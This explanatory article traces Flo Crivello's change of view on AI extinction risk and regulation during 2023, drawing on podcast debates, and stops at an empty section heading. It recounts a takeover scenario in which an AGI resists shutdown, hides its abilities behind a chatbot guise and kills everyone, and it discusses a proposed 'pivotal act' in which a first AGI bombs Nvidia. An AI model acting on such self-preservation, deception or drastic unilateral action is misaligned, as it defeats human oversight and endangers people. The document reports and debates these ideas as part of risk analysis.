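# Flo Crivello's 2023 turn from technology optimism to concern about human extinction from AI

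## Who is Flo Crivello, and what did he think about AI risk in early 2023?

Florent "Flo" Crivello is a software engineer and entrepreneur who founded Lindy, a company that sells AI agents. These agents are software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with other programs, such as arranging a meeting by email. During 2023 he became a public advocate of regulating advanced AI, arguing that it might cause human extinction.

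The debate he joined is about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Crivello mostly has in mind extinction caused by AI systems that did not yet exist in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. People who fear extinction generally doubt that researchers will know how to do this by the time AGI arrives.

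### From Uber to Lindy

Crivello trained as a software engineer and spent five years at Uber in product roles, he said in Cerebral Valley's *CV Deep Dive*. He built up Uber's program for paying gig workers to charge its bikes and scooters, and in 2018 he was a founding member of Uber Works, a staffing business, according to Product School's *Florent Crivello*. His first company, Teamflow, made a virtual office for remote teams. Investors had put $50 million into it by July 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Virtual office startup Teamflow raises $35M in new funding* (2021).

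Crivello told Cerebral Valley that the release of GPT-3, an early language model from the AI company OpenAI, excited him and his colleagues. He turned Teamflow into Lindy and fired two-thirds of the staff in the process, which he discussed in SaaS Club's *Lindy founder Flo Crivello on finding product market fit*. The $50 million that Lindy was said to have raised at its launch is therefore probably Teamflow's money.

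Crivello announced Lindy in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market. On launch day he explained the product to Nathan Labenz, co-host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Assistant Revolution with Flo Crivello of Lindy.AI*. When a user types a request, Lindy writes a small program to carry it out, such as one that checks a calendar and drafts an email with free times, and then discards the program. Before acting, the software compares its confidence in the action with the harm a mistake would do. It can search a mailbox without asking, but it must ask before it sends an email or buys anything. Most of this ran on GPT-4.

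Crivello's politics made him an unlikely supporter of regulation. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*, from November 2023, he called himself a libertarian and said this came from his time at Uber, where he saw cartels and regulatory capture (established interests bending the rules in their own favour) first-hand. He distrusted central planning before he worried about AI. In *The Efficiency-Destroying Magic of Tidying Up*, Crivello (2019) drew on the political scientist James Scott to criticise planners who mistake complexity for chaos and rearrange it from above.

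He was nonetheless alert to manipulation by AI before 2023. In November 2022 he posted about Cicero, an AI system that Meta (2022) had just announced. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. It predicted what each player would do, chose a plan, and wrote messages to persuade the others to go along with it. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Meta also found that people often preferred working with Cicero to other humans. Cicero could only play Diplomacy and sometimes contradicted itself, so it was at most an early sign of what a persuasive machine might do.

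When Labenz asked about hopes and fears at the end of the launch-day interview, Crivello named misinformation and a "low but non-zero" chance that things go very wrong with AGI, which he placed in the very long term. Asked for a remedy, he said that AI needed regulation, though he acknowledged that this was an uncharacteristic view for him. He argued that nobody trusts airlines, banks or builders to regulate themselves on safety, and that AI should be no different. He therefore already supported some government action in the spring, not just from the autumn, although he argued against a pause in AI training about ten days after the interview.

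### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. They wanted laboratories and governments to use the time for shared safety standards, new oversight, and research into how the models work inside. They did not want to halt AI development in general.

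On 31 March Crivello debated the letter with Labenz and Anton Troynikov of Chroma, which makes databases for AI applications. Erik Torenberg hosted. The recording first came out as Moment of Zen's *AI open letter debate, "pausers", and what we're all scared of* (2023), and the transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*.

Labenz supported the pause. He had spent months as a "red teamer" for GPT-4, looking for harmful behaviour before its release, and some of the prompts he had reported still worked on the public version. He thought GPT-4 was safe to deploy, but mainly because its abilities were limited. Troynikov opposed the pause and doubted that there was an extinction risk. Crivello's position lay between theirs. He opposed the pause but put existential risk at "perhaps as much as 5 or 10%", and said he leaned towards optimism and was still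 making up his mind.

Labenz found this hard to follow. His own gut figure was about 10%, and he thought anyone with such a figure should be willing to spend six months on it. Crivello replied that he had considered signing. They agreed on the size of the danger and on one of the main reasons for it, that nobody can foresee what the next model will be able to do. Labenz's example was a test in which a person takes a very favourable bet and loses, and the right answer is that taking the bet was still correct. OpenAI had found that larger models did worse on this test, up to GPT-3, but that GPT-4 got it almost perfectly right. Crivello agreed that GPT-4 did not prepare anyone for GPT-5. He disputed the remedy but admitted that he was at a loss for a better one.

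### Why an AI might turn on people

Crivello began by explaining the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about AI for some 20 years, because Crivello thought most critics were dismissing it without reading it. He thought the argument rested mainly on instrumental convergence, the claim that an agent will pursue the same few sub-goals whatever its final goal is, since those sub-goals help with almost anything. It will try to stay in existence, gather resources, and stop anyone from changing its goals. An AGI that reasons this way has a motive to treat people as a threat, because people can switch it off or alter it.

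The rest of the scenario follows from that motive and doesn't require the AGI to hate anyone. The AGI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than its makers. It foresees that they would panic and shut it down if they knew, so it pretends to be an ordinary chatbot, prepares in secret, and kills everyone once its plan is ready.

Crivello then argued that the safety writers confuse a learning process with a goal, which he considered the best objection to them. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Some writers conclude that a powerful model would care about prediction above all else and might wreck the world to make it more predictable. Crivello compared the model to the human brain, which he said also learns by predicting and by reducing surprise, though no person makes reducing surprise their aim in life. GPT-4 also doesn't steer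 conversations towards easily predicted replies, but works on whatever goal the user supplies.

The objection is a good reply to anyone who infers a system's goals directly from its training method. It is much weaker against instrumental convergence, which is supposed to hold for any goal, including one a user types in. Crivello seems to have seen this, since he went on to say he still thought humanity was in danger.

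### Could intelligence alone take over the world?

Troynikov objected to a later step in the scenario. Even if an AI had penetrated every computer network on Earth, he argued, people could still cut the electricity and cooling water to its data centres. Large computing clusters also need constant maintenance, and at that scale even cosmic radiation causes serious faults. Long, intricate plans have more places to fail, however clever the planner is. He thought the crux was whether intelligence is enough to manipulate the physical world at will, and he firmly believed it was not.

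Crivello replied that the machinery already existed. He said factories have robot arms and pick-and-place machines that lack only good software, which an advanced AI would have in abundance. He pointed out that a snake can do a great deal even though it is stupid and has few moving parts. Troynikov answered that robots are bad for many reasons besides their software, and that if the robots of 2023 rebelled, people would only have to wait two or three hours. He added that an industrial economy needs tools ranging from oil refineries to electron microscopes, each of which depends on other tools.

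Troynikov had the stronger argument about the hardware of the day. Crivello needed evidence that software was the only bottleneck, but he offered an analogy instead. But the off switch protects people only if they know to use it, and the AI in Crivello's scenario hides its abilities until it no longer depends on people. Troynikov called such a chain of unnoticed events implausible. He also complained that whenever he showed one takeover story to be far-fetched, its defenders fell back on saying that a superintelligence could do anything, which leaves engineers with nothing definite to guard against.

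The two came closer to agreeing about deliberate misuse. Troynikov granted that a cheap machine that could reason like an expert would help people who want to commit mass murder but lack the knowledge. Crivello added that attackers usually adopt new tools faster than defenders, and he expected hackers to use new models well before large companies did. Troynikov hoped the same machines would help everyone else reason about defences. Crivello shared that hope for the long run but predicted five or ten very strange years first.

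### Why Crivello opposed the pause

Crivello's first complaint was that nobody had said what the six months were for. He saw no breakthrough from 20 years of alignment research. If he ran a laboratory and his safety team asked for a pause, he would want a roadmap. Labenz answered that for most of those 20 years there had been nothing like GPT-4 to study. He said researchers were now making progress on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and that nobody outside OpenAI had yet had access to GPT-4's internals. As a modest test of progress, he suggested that OpenAI could fix the faults he had reported. Labenz's reply answers Crivello's point about the past 20 years better than it answers his demand for a plan.

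Crivello's biggest worry was that a short pause would be extended. He gave the example of American airport security, which began as a response to terrorism and still had passengers taking off their shoes. He feared that six months would become 12, then 24, then 36, until an obscure laboratory in Russia built the first AGI. Torenberg offered the old joke that a person who calls in the government to solve a problem now has two problems. Crivello said "Exactly", although he had called for regulation ten days earlier. Labenz objected that he was asking a handful of executives to pause voluntarily, with no new state power. He then weakened his case by admitting that, in their place, he would probably choose to wait again after six months.

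Crivello said that China would not stop either. Labenz thought that nobody should be very confident about China, whose government had reversed its COVID policy almost overnight and cracked down on its video game and tutoring industries. He thought such a government might well become alarmed by AGI, and that a Western slowdown could make it easier for China to slow down too. Neither man had evidence about Chinese plans for large models. Troynikov made the more general point that a voluntary pause stops careful developers and leaves the field to careless ones.

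Crivello also raised the problem of an overhang, meaning unused potential in existing models or chips that could come into use suddenly. He believed that a model's performance depends mostly on the computing power behind it. Nvidia would keep making chips during a pause, he argued, and Microsoft would keep building data centres. When the pause ended, laboratories would therefore jump straight to where they would have been without it, and he thought this sudden jump might be more dangerous than steady progress. Labenz never answered this argument directly.

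These arguments reflected Crivello's general faith in technology. He said that people who tried to stop it had always been on the wrong side of history, and that progress was fragile enough to stall for centuries, as he believed it had in the Middle Ages. Labenz agreed that a pause had a downside, but he thought much of the benefit was already available, since GPT-4 had barely reached the public and medical advice for the world's poor would not require a stronger model.

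### Russian roulette and the first AGI

Crivello compared the danger to Russian roulette in which nobody knows how many bullets are in the gun or how many times humanity will pull the trigger. Each pull stands for one new AGI. By his account, Yudkowsky sees five bullets in six chambers and a million pulls to come. The number of pulls is so high because software is easy to copy. Crivello expected GPT-4 to run on a laptop within 12 to 24 months, and thought that one AGI would soon become a million in the same way. But he thought the gun was much safer, with one bullet in 1,000 chambers.

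He did not work the numbers out, but they are simple. If the pulls are independent of each other and each carries a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of surviving *n* pulls is

0.999^*n*

That comes to 99.9% after one pull, about 37% after 1,000, and effectively zero after a million. Crivello's overall estimate of 5 to 10% corresponds to only about 51 to 105 pulls. A million pulls would carry a 5 to 10% risk in total only if the risk of each were roughly one in 10 to 20 million.

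The assumption of independence is doubtful. A million copies of one model share its flaws, so if the first copy is safe, the others probably are too, at least until somebody retrains them or instructs them to kill. Crivello himself hoped that the first AGI, if its makers got it right, would carry out what safety researchers call a pivotal act, a drastic step that stops anyone from building a dangerous one afterwards. He suggested it might bomb Nvidia, or alter the Linux operating system so that computers could no longer multiply matrices, the basic operation of neural networks. On this view, nearly all the risk that matters lies in the first AGI, and he said that getting it right was the only thing he cared about.

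The plan would work only if that first machine were strong enough to impose its will on the whole world, a power Troynikov denied that intelligence confers, and so well aligned that people would be glad of the result. Crivello gave no argument for odds of one in 1,000, and he had just said that alignment research had made no progress in 20 years.

It does explain why he cared so much about who was ahead. OpenAI led the field, and he believed that its chief executive, Sam Altman, meant well. He preferred Altman to Musk or China, and worried that a pause might let somebody worse overtake OpenAI. Labenz doubted this, saying that perhaps five organisations could train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months and that OpenAI would still be in front when the pause ended. If Labenz was right, a pause of only six months would have left OpenAI in the lead, and Crivello's case against it rested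 mainly on his fear that it would last much longer.

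## What had changed by November 2023, and what had not?

Crivello returned to The Cognitive Revolution for an episode released on 3 November 2023. He and Labenz recorded it the week President Biden issued an executive order on AI, during a summit on AI safety in Britain. Labenz introduced him as "increasingly outspoken" about existential risk. Crivello had changed his view of what to do about that risk since the debate of 31 March, though his estimate of it had barely moved.

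| | 31 March 2023 | Early November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | "perhaps as much as 5 or 10%" | "even if it's 10 percent" |
| Most likely outcome | Good, after some very strange years | Good, after much disruption |
| Arrival of AGI | Not far away | Better than even odds in 2 to 8 years |
| Alignment research | No progress in 20 years | Making good progress |
| China | Would not pause | Could agree to coordinate |
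| Limits on AI development | A pause would probably do harm | Worth having even if badly made |

In November, Crivello said he did not think doom was 99% likely, and that even a 10% chance would be reason to be very worried. The 10% was hypothetical, so these remarks don't show that his estimate of the risk had risen since the spring. The word "turn" therefore fits his policy view better than his risk estimate.

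By November, Crivello expected cartels and vested interests to shape the rules, and governments to "screw up 90% of it", but he accepted this in order to reduce the risk of human extinction. In March, he had treated his fear that a temporary measure would become permanent as a reason to do nothing. The reversal was only partial, since he had already called for regulation on Lindy's launch day, and in November he never said that the six-month pause would have been right.

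### How the same odds led to a different conclusion

In March Crivello and Labenz had put the risk at about the same level and still disagreed about the pause, so the figure alone cannot explain Crivello's later view. It also matters how much of the risk a policy removes. If *p* is the chance of extinction and *r* is the fraction of it that a policy removes, the policy raises humanity's chance of survival by

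*p* × *r*

In March Crivello thought that a pause would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction and might increase it. If that risk is 10% and a clumsy set of rules removes a tenth of it, the chance of survival rises by one percentage point. For eight billion people, that is 80 million lives saved in expectation, which would justify a great deal of bad regulation. However, Crivello didn't estimate in November how much regulation would reduce the risk. If rules give reckless developers the lead, as he had feared in the spring, they increase the risk, and the high stakes become a reason to oppose them.

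His opinion of safety research had improved since March. He now called the AI company Anthropic's technical work "absolutely brilliant" and said the safety side was winning. He also thought China and the West could cooperate, because there were few players and they dealt with each other repeatedly. In game theory, repetition makes cooperation easier because a player who cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. This works only if the others can detect the cheating and survive it, and a secret project that produced a superintelligence might leave nobody able to retaliate.

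He now used some of his old premises to support the new conclusion. In March he used the Middle Ages to argue that progress is fragile and that people should not risk stopping it. In November he used the same example, along with North Korea, to argue that people can stop progress if they want to, so advanced AI is not inevitable. He also pointed out that some of his opponents contradicted themselves by calling AI unstoppable while complaining that regulation would stop it. He was not entirely consistent himself, since earlier in the episode he had dismissed California's troubles with self-driving cars on the grounds that "you can't really stop progress".

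### AI as a new form of life

Crivello still wanted fewer rules for self-driving cars and nearly every other technology. He justified treating AI differently by saying that it was a new form of life. When Labenz asked whether this was an analogy, Crivello replied that he meant it "pretty literally".

Crivello's argument starts with the growing self-organisation of matter since the Big Bang. Subatomic particles formed atoms, and atoms formed molecules. Generations of stars produced heavier material, from which proteins, RNA and eventually cells arose. Cells combined into larger organisms, some of which developed brains, and the process has so far led to people. He suggested that this trend might follow from the second law of thermodynamics, and mentioned *Into the Cool*, a book on energy and life that is popular in effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement whose members want AI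 developed as fast as possible.

He then asked why the process should stop with humans. The leap from bacteria to humans was enormous, and no law of nature forbids another as large, perhaps to a being the size of a planet or galaxy. He thought silicon had many advantages over carbon as a material for intelligence. AI might therefore be the next step, and he hoped people could manage the transition without being destroyed.

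The argument is good against anyone who assumes that human intelligence is the highest possible, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a higher one is coming soon. Most matter in the universe never became anything more complicated than hydrogen or helium, so anyone who draws a line from the Big Bang to humans is choosing one unusual path in hindsight. The second law of thermodynamics allows order to grow in one place if disorder grows by more elsewhere, but it does not require ever more complex beings.

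Labenz had also suggested tests of whether AI is literally alive, such as whether it can reproduce and is subject to evolution. Crivello did not answer either question, and he did not claim that AI systems have experiences. When Labenz asked whether it mattered if it felt like something to be GPT-4, he answered "mu", a Zen Buddhist term used to reject a question. He seems to have used "life" to mean matter that organises itself and pursues goals. That definition is enough for his worry about extinction, since a system can be dangerous without feeling anything.

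### From GPT-4 to a seed AI

Crivello's timetable rested on his belief that GPT-4 was already the most important component of AGI, its "reasoning module", and that the remaining work was engineering outside the model rather than research. In March he had applied the idea of an overhang to chips that would pile up during a pause, and in November he applied it to unused abilities in a finished model.

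He cited Bitcoin as a precedent, saying it combined technology that had already existed for some time. He also pointed to recent findings that a model does better when told to take a deep breath or to step back from the problem. If a few words could help that much, he thought, better software around the model might do far more. Bitcoin shows that an overhang can exist, but not that GPT-4 had one large enough to reach AGI.

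Labenz told him this put him in a small minority. GPT-4 could not reliably play tic-tac-toe, which made Labenz doubt that it had a well-developed picture of the world. He disliked dismissing a capable system over simple failures, but thought such failures might reveal something.

Crivello replied by narrowing the definition of AGI. For the rest of the conversation, he would use the term to mean a seed AI, one that can improve itself repeatedly until it leads to superintelligence. Such a system would have to be a good enough programmer, chip designer or AI researcher to increase its own ability to improve, but it could be worse than the average human at that work and unable to play tic-tac-toe.

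Crivello believed that GPT-4 understood things, but he argued that his case would hold even if it had only absorbed its training data and filled in the gaps. He asked Labenz to imagine a many-dimensional space in which each point is a piece of training data. The model performs well where the points are dense and badly elsewhere, and it needs far denser data than a person does. Crivello called the region where it performs well the "convex hull".

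He said that region contains the sum of human knowledge, and he told Labenz that GPT-4 already knew more than Labenz did. An AI doing research that had read every paper in AI, mathematics and biology, and the whole internet, would therefore beat a human researcher on problems similar to those it had seen. Prompts could widen that range of problems, because when a model restates an unusual problem in general terms, it brings the problem closer to what it has seen before. Crivello concluded that if GPT-4 was not a seed AI, "for sure GPT-5 is one".

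Crivello was really describing a region of dense data, and the term "convex hull" doesn't quite fit. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. If the points form a ring, the hull includes the empty centre, although there are no data nearby. In a space with very many dimensions, new points also usually fall outside the hull of any sample of realistic size. Crivello's argument works just as well if "convex hull" is replaced with "region of dense data".

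A more serious difficulty is that research aims to find things nobody has written down yet. Wide reading helps a researcher find a forgotten method or combine two fields, but it doesn't guarantee good judgment about which new idea will work. Still, much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and adjusting settings, tasks that resemble material in the training data. Crivello's argument makes it plausible that a model could help with AI research well before it could do all of it.

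### Does useful help lead to runaway improvement?

Crivello treated the remaining step as a matter of mathematics: once a system enters the loop of self-improvement, the rest follows. But the mathematics depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose that an AI makes an improvement of size 1, and that every improvement makes possible another one *k* times as large. The total gain is

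1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first improvement. The total is only twice the first improvement when *k* is 0.5, and ten times the first improvement when *k* is 0.9. It grows without limit only if *k* is at least 1. Crivello's test of making a positive difference is much weaker, because it requires only that *k* be above zero.

He seems to have sensed a threshold, because he later spoke of many small improvements reaching "escape velocity" or going "super critical". A nuclear chain reaction becomes supercritical when each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. He offered no evidence that AI research was near the equivalent point.

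Labenz described an experiment, which he thought came from Microsoft, that illustrates the difference. Researchers wrote a simple program that used a language model to improve other software, then ran the program on itself repeatedly. It came up with advanced search methods, including some that Labenz barely recognised, and got better at its task before levelling off. Labenz said it levelled off because it could not change how the underlying model was trained. He pointed out that an AI with access to its own training would escape that limit, and he thought GPT-4 could probably already try out variations on its own design. Such an AI would still have to wait for chips and for the results of large experiments.

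### What influenced him, and when

Crivello gave several reasons for thinking that self-improvement had begun. The earliest was that several people at OpenAI and other laboratories had told him that they already had AGI and that there would be a slow takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI improves rapidly towards superintelligence, partly through its own work. He cautioned that this was not necessarily OpenAI's official position. These remarks are second-hand, from people he did not name, whose employers stood to benefit from impressive claims.

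Crivello said he heard the remarks at the beginning of 2023, before GPT-4 was widely available, and that he did not yet agree with them. Since he heard them before he argued against the pause, they cannot by themselves explain why he later favoured stronger controls.

He also said that more and more experts were warning of extinction, and he praised Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for raising public awareness. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2023). Crivello did not mention the statement. It came out between his two recordings and fits his remark about experts, but Bengio and other well-known researchers had already signed the pause letter in March, and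 that had not persuaded him.

The technical evidence was more recent. Labenz brought up Eureka, a system Nvidia had presented in October that used GPT-4 to write reward functions for training robot hands. A reward function is a formula that scores a robot's attempts so that it can learn from them. Labenz was impressed that GPT-4 wrote these functions better than human experts, and Crivello took it as a sign that AI could help with AI research. Crivello added that Nvidia had also trained a model to help design chips.

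His other example was Lindy, his own company's product, which was writing its own integrations (the code that connects it to other programs) and a growing share of the rest of its code. This made Lindy more useful, but it did not make GPT-4, the underlying model, more intelligent. Eureka is closer to what Crivello had in mind, although training robot hands better doesn't improve the language model either.

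None of this dates the change precisely. *Flo Crivello Says A.I. Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (Dowzicky, 2023), an April interview for Reason magazine that fell between the two recordings, was about how AI would change work. Labenz's introduction implies that Crivello had been speaking out for some time before November, so Eureka, which was only two weeks old, probably did not prompt the change. He discussed evolution, digital life and the executive order again in *Evolution of intelligence, Digital life, AGI* (Joshi, 2023), an episode released on 13 November.

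Crivello therefore changed his mind between 31 March and the beginning of November. He is not known to have said when or why. The influences he named in November were his reasons for the view he held then, but they may not be what changed his mind.

### How his forecasts have fared

Crivello had forecast that GPT-4 would run on a laptop by March 2025. Troynikov doubted it, pointing to Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's Llama that he thought did not even match GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. Crivello then hedged in the same debate, saying it might take one year, two or ten.

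His original forecast held up fairly well. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, and the programmer Simon Willison ran it on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory and judged it to be in GPT-4's class. Crivello feared that powerful AI would spread to everyone, so an equally capable model counts. The forecast fails if it means GPT-4 itself on an ordinary laptop, because Willison's laptop was an expensive one and OpenAI had not released GPT-4 for people to run themselves.

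GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Crivello had been sure it would be a seed AI, but whether it was depends on which half of his definition one applies. If a seed AI only has to make some positive difference to the next model, GPT-5 qualified, because it could help programmers at an AI company write code. GPT-4 could do that too, so it was almost impossible for the forecast to be wrong in this sense. If a seed AI must set off a self-sustaining rise to superintelligence, GPT-5 did not qualify, because people went on directing the work that produced its successors.

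His forecast for AGI is harder to judge because he made it before he changed the definition. He first gave "proper AGI" a better than even chance of emerging in 2 to 8 years, or between November 2025 and November 2031, and a moment later he called the chance 50%. He then said that by AGI he meant a seed AI. Under that definition, his forecasts for AGI and GPT-5 don't fit together well. If GPT-5 was sure to be a seed AI, AGI was sure to arrive with it, and odds near 50% were far too low unless he doubted that OpenAI would release GPT-5 within eight years.

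If AGI means an AI that makes any positive difference to its own development, it existed before his window opened, because GPT-4 already did this. If it means human-level ability in general, whether it has arrived depends on which tasks one counts. Crivello declared in July 2026 that it had. In the March debate, Labenz recalled a stricter definition from OpenAI, under which AGI must outperform people at all economically valuable work. That includes much physical work, and AI had not met this standard by December 2026, with almost five years of Crivello's window left.

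He also expected ASI to take no more than 30 years. That means by 2053 if he was counting from the interview, but it could be as late as 2061 if he was counting from the arrival of AGI. Either reading allows for decades between a self-improving AI and a superintelligence, a much slower takeoff than the sudden escape he described when he spoke of AI going supercritical.

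## What did he want governments to do, and where did he part from accelerationists?

In November 2023 Crivello told Labenz that he was "largely in the e/acc camp", and he agreed with accelerationists about almost every technology except advanced AI. In the same conversation he asked for a switch that could turn off every data-centre AI chip at once, a proposal few accelerationists would accept.

### What Crivello shared with e/acc

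The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more energy. They infer that the universe favours life, then intelligence, and then markets, which they also regard as a form of intelligence. They argue that people should speed this process up, and call doing so following the "will of the universe".

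They also make two arguments against regulation that do not depend on the physics. The first is that governments rely on simple models of a society too complicated to predict, so their interventions go wrong. The second is that regulation reduces variety. They cite Fisher's theorem, a result in genetics, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, a society that tries many things at once should improve faster than one that permits only a few.

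Crivello had made nearly the same complaint about planners in his 2019 essay on tidying up. He told Labenz that the world was full of cartels, whether private companies, unions or government bodies, that would happily shrink the pie to get a larger slice, an idea he credited to the economist Mancur Olson. As an example of a foolish rule, he cited an early law that required someone to walk in front of each motor car with a flag.

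But Fisher's theorem applies to populations in which the less fit die out and the fitter replace them. Start-ups are similar, because one can fail without destroying the others. If a single experiment could kill everyone, more variety would make that experiment more likely, and nobody would be left to learn from the result. This is the main reason to treat extinction differently from other risks, and Jezos and bayeslord do not answer it. They write instead that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, whereas Crivello wanted people to survive the arrival of AI.

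The two sides were closer on technical safety. In *grimes v. e/acc*, a March 2023 Twitter conversation with the musician Grimes, Jezos said that of course he wanted AI to be aligned, and bayeslord praised Anthropic's work on interpretability. Both objected to using safety to justify state power. Bayeslord predicted that requiring a licence to use an A100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, would backfire, while Crivello was soon asking for much stronger measures than licensing.

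### Was safety an excuse for a cartel?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was the best-known opponent of AI regulation. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) in June and his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called the manifesto "libertarian-ish" in its aversion to regulation. Crivello replied to Andreessen on the podcast about two weeks after the manifesto appeared.

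Crivello said he understood Andreessen's reaction. Cartels and regulatory capture had done so much damage that Andreessen had learned to recognise the pattern, and he saw it again in AI. Crivello thought this suspicion was generally justified but wrong in this case, because AI was a new form of life and might cause human extinction.

That reply was unlikely to persuade either group of opponents. Fudzilla (2023) quoted Andreessen as writing that AI would no more come to life than a toaster. Jezos and bayeslord were happy for intelligence to move beyond biology. Crivello would have done better to argue from what AI might be able to do.

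His other reply was that OpenAI's founders had worried about safety from the first day, before there was any industry to capture. If they had been plotting to shut out competitors all along, he said, it was "one hell of a plan". He also recalled an interview from between 2017 and 2020 in which Andreessen had said there was nothing to fear because the experts were not afraid. More experts were now afraid, and Crivello complained that Andreessen attributed this to regulatory capture.

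However, the accelerationist argument does not require anyone to be lying. Andreessen's essay has a section on "Baptists and Bootleggers", named after an economist's account of Prohibition in America. Baptists sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers supported the same ban because it let them sell alcohol without legal competition. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually get what they want in such alliances. His example was American banking reform after 2008, which was meant to deal with banks that were too big to fail but left the largest ones bigger than before.

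Amjad Masad, the founder of the coding company Replit, made the same argument about AI in *grimes v. e/acc*. He believed many powerful people in Silicon Valley meant well, but he expected their companies to use talk of doom to "pull the ladder up" behind them. There was some evidence for this, as by June 2023 Altman had recommended licences for AI systems above a certain capability level, although he said he opposed regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2023).

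OpenAI's history therefore counts against the charge that its founders invented the danger, but not against the charge that large companies would profit from regulation. Crivello largely conceded the second charge when he said he expected vested interests to shape the rules. He could also have said that a rule covering only the largest training runs burdens the leading companies and leaves most start-ups alone, though that defence gets weaker as newcomers grow large enough for the rule to cover them.

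Crivello made a similar point about experts' sincerity in an October 2026 post, sharing a passage that probably came from *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published that month. Alexander's main evidence predates OpenAI. In 2013, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity with Yudkowsky, though he did not yet work in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher.

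A story in the same essay supports the other side. In 2017 Amodei hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI lead a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Even if OpenAI was founded out of concern for safety, the people most concerned about it did not always get their way.

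Sincere people can also be wrong. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe their warnings but denies that this gives anyone else a reason to believe them. He points out that nearly all of the insiders belong to one intellectual community, the Rationalists. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even a sincere warning can help a company, because a product that might kill everyone sounds powerful.

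Some accelerationists accused safety advocates of fanaticism rather than greed. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Jezos wrote that infiltration and subversion had always been the advocates' plan (Fortune, 2023). Crivello's arguments conflict with those of Jezos, bayeslord and Andreessen, but few if any direct exchanges between him and them survive.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications), and to share the results of their safety tests. Crivello had expected much worse, such as elderly officials demanding a report from anyone who installed Microsoft Office in their AI. He was pleasantly surprised that the government had acted quickly and chosen a sensible quantity to measure.

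He also thought that researchers would find ways around it. His main example was better algorithms, which let a company train an equally capable model with less computation. Suppose that algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year. After *t* years, a company can match a model that once took 10^26 operations with only

10^26 / *g*^*t*

If *g* is 3, the company needs about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, or 1/27 of the threshold. Labenz mentioned proposals to lower the threshold over time to keep up with such gains. He thought it would be hard to win support for them, because people do not like to accept rules for technology that nobody has invented yet.

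President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so nobody can say how well it would have worked over several years. But Crivello was right about the loophole. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about one-thirtieth of the threshold. The order let the Commerce Department change the threshold, and officials might have lowered it in time. Otherwise, an American company could have trained an equally strong model without reporting it.

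### Why he wanted to regulate chips

Crivello did not think reports would solve the problem in any case. Labenz asked him about a popular alternative, regulating the uses of AI models but not their development, so that medical regulators would handle medical AI and so on. Crivello argued that the more harm an object can do, the stronger the case for controlling who has it as well as what they do with it. A government can let anyone buy a fork and only forbid stabbing people with it, but he thought this approach was already a bad policy for the AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, and absurd for enriched uranium.

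He then argued that governments should control AI through advanced chips. Thousands of start-ups build applications, and a teenager could build one in a garage, but only a few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. A regulator would need to control only one of the three. Crivello thought that civilisation would do fine if chips never improved again, though he was not proposing this.

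The comparison with uranium supports controls on possession, but the computation needed for a given level of AI shrinks every year, unlike the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb. Better algorithms weaken both chip controls and reporting thresholds, because a smaller cluster is easier to build and hide. But even DeepSeek-V3 needed 2,048 Nvidia chips, so controlling chips could still slow a developer down.

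By Crivello's own account, rules for new chips might also come too late. He told Labenz that there was a "huge" overhang in existing chips, so the ones companies had already bought might be enough for AGI.

### A remote switch in every data-centre GPU

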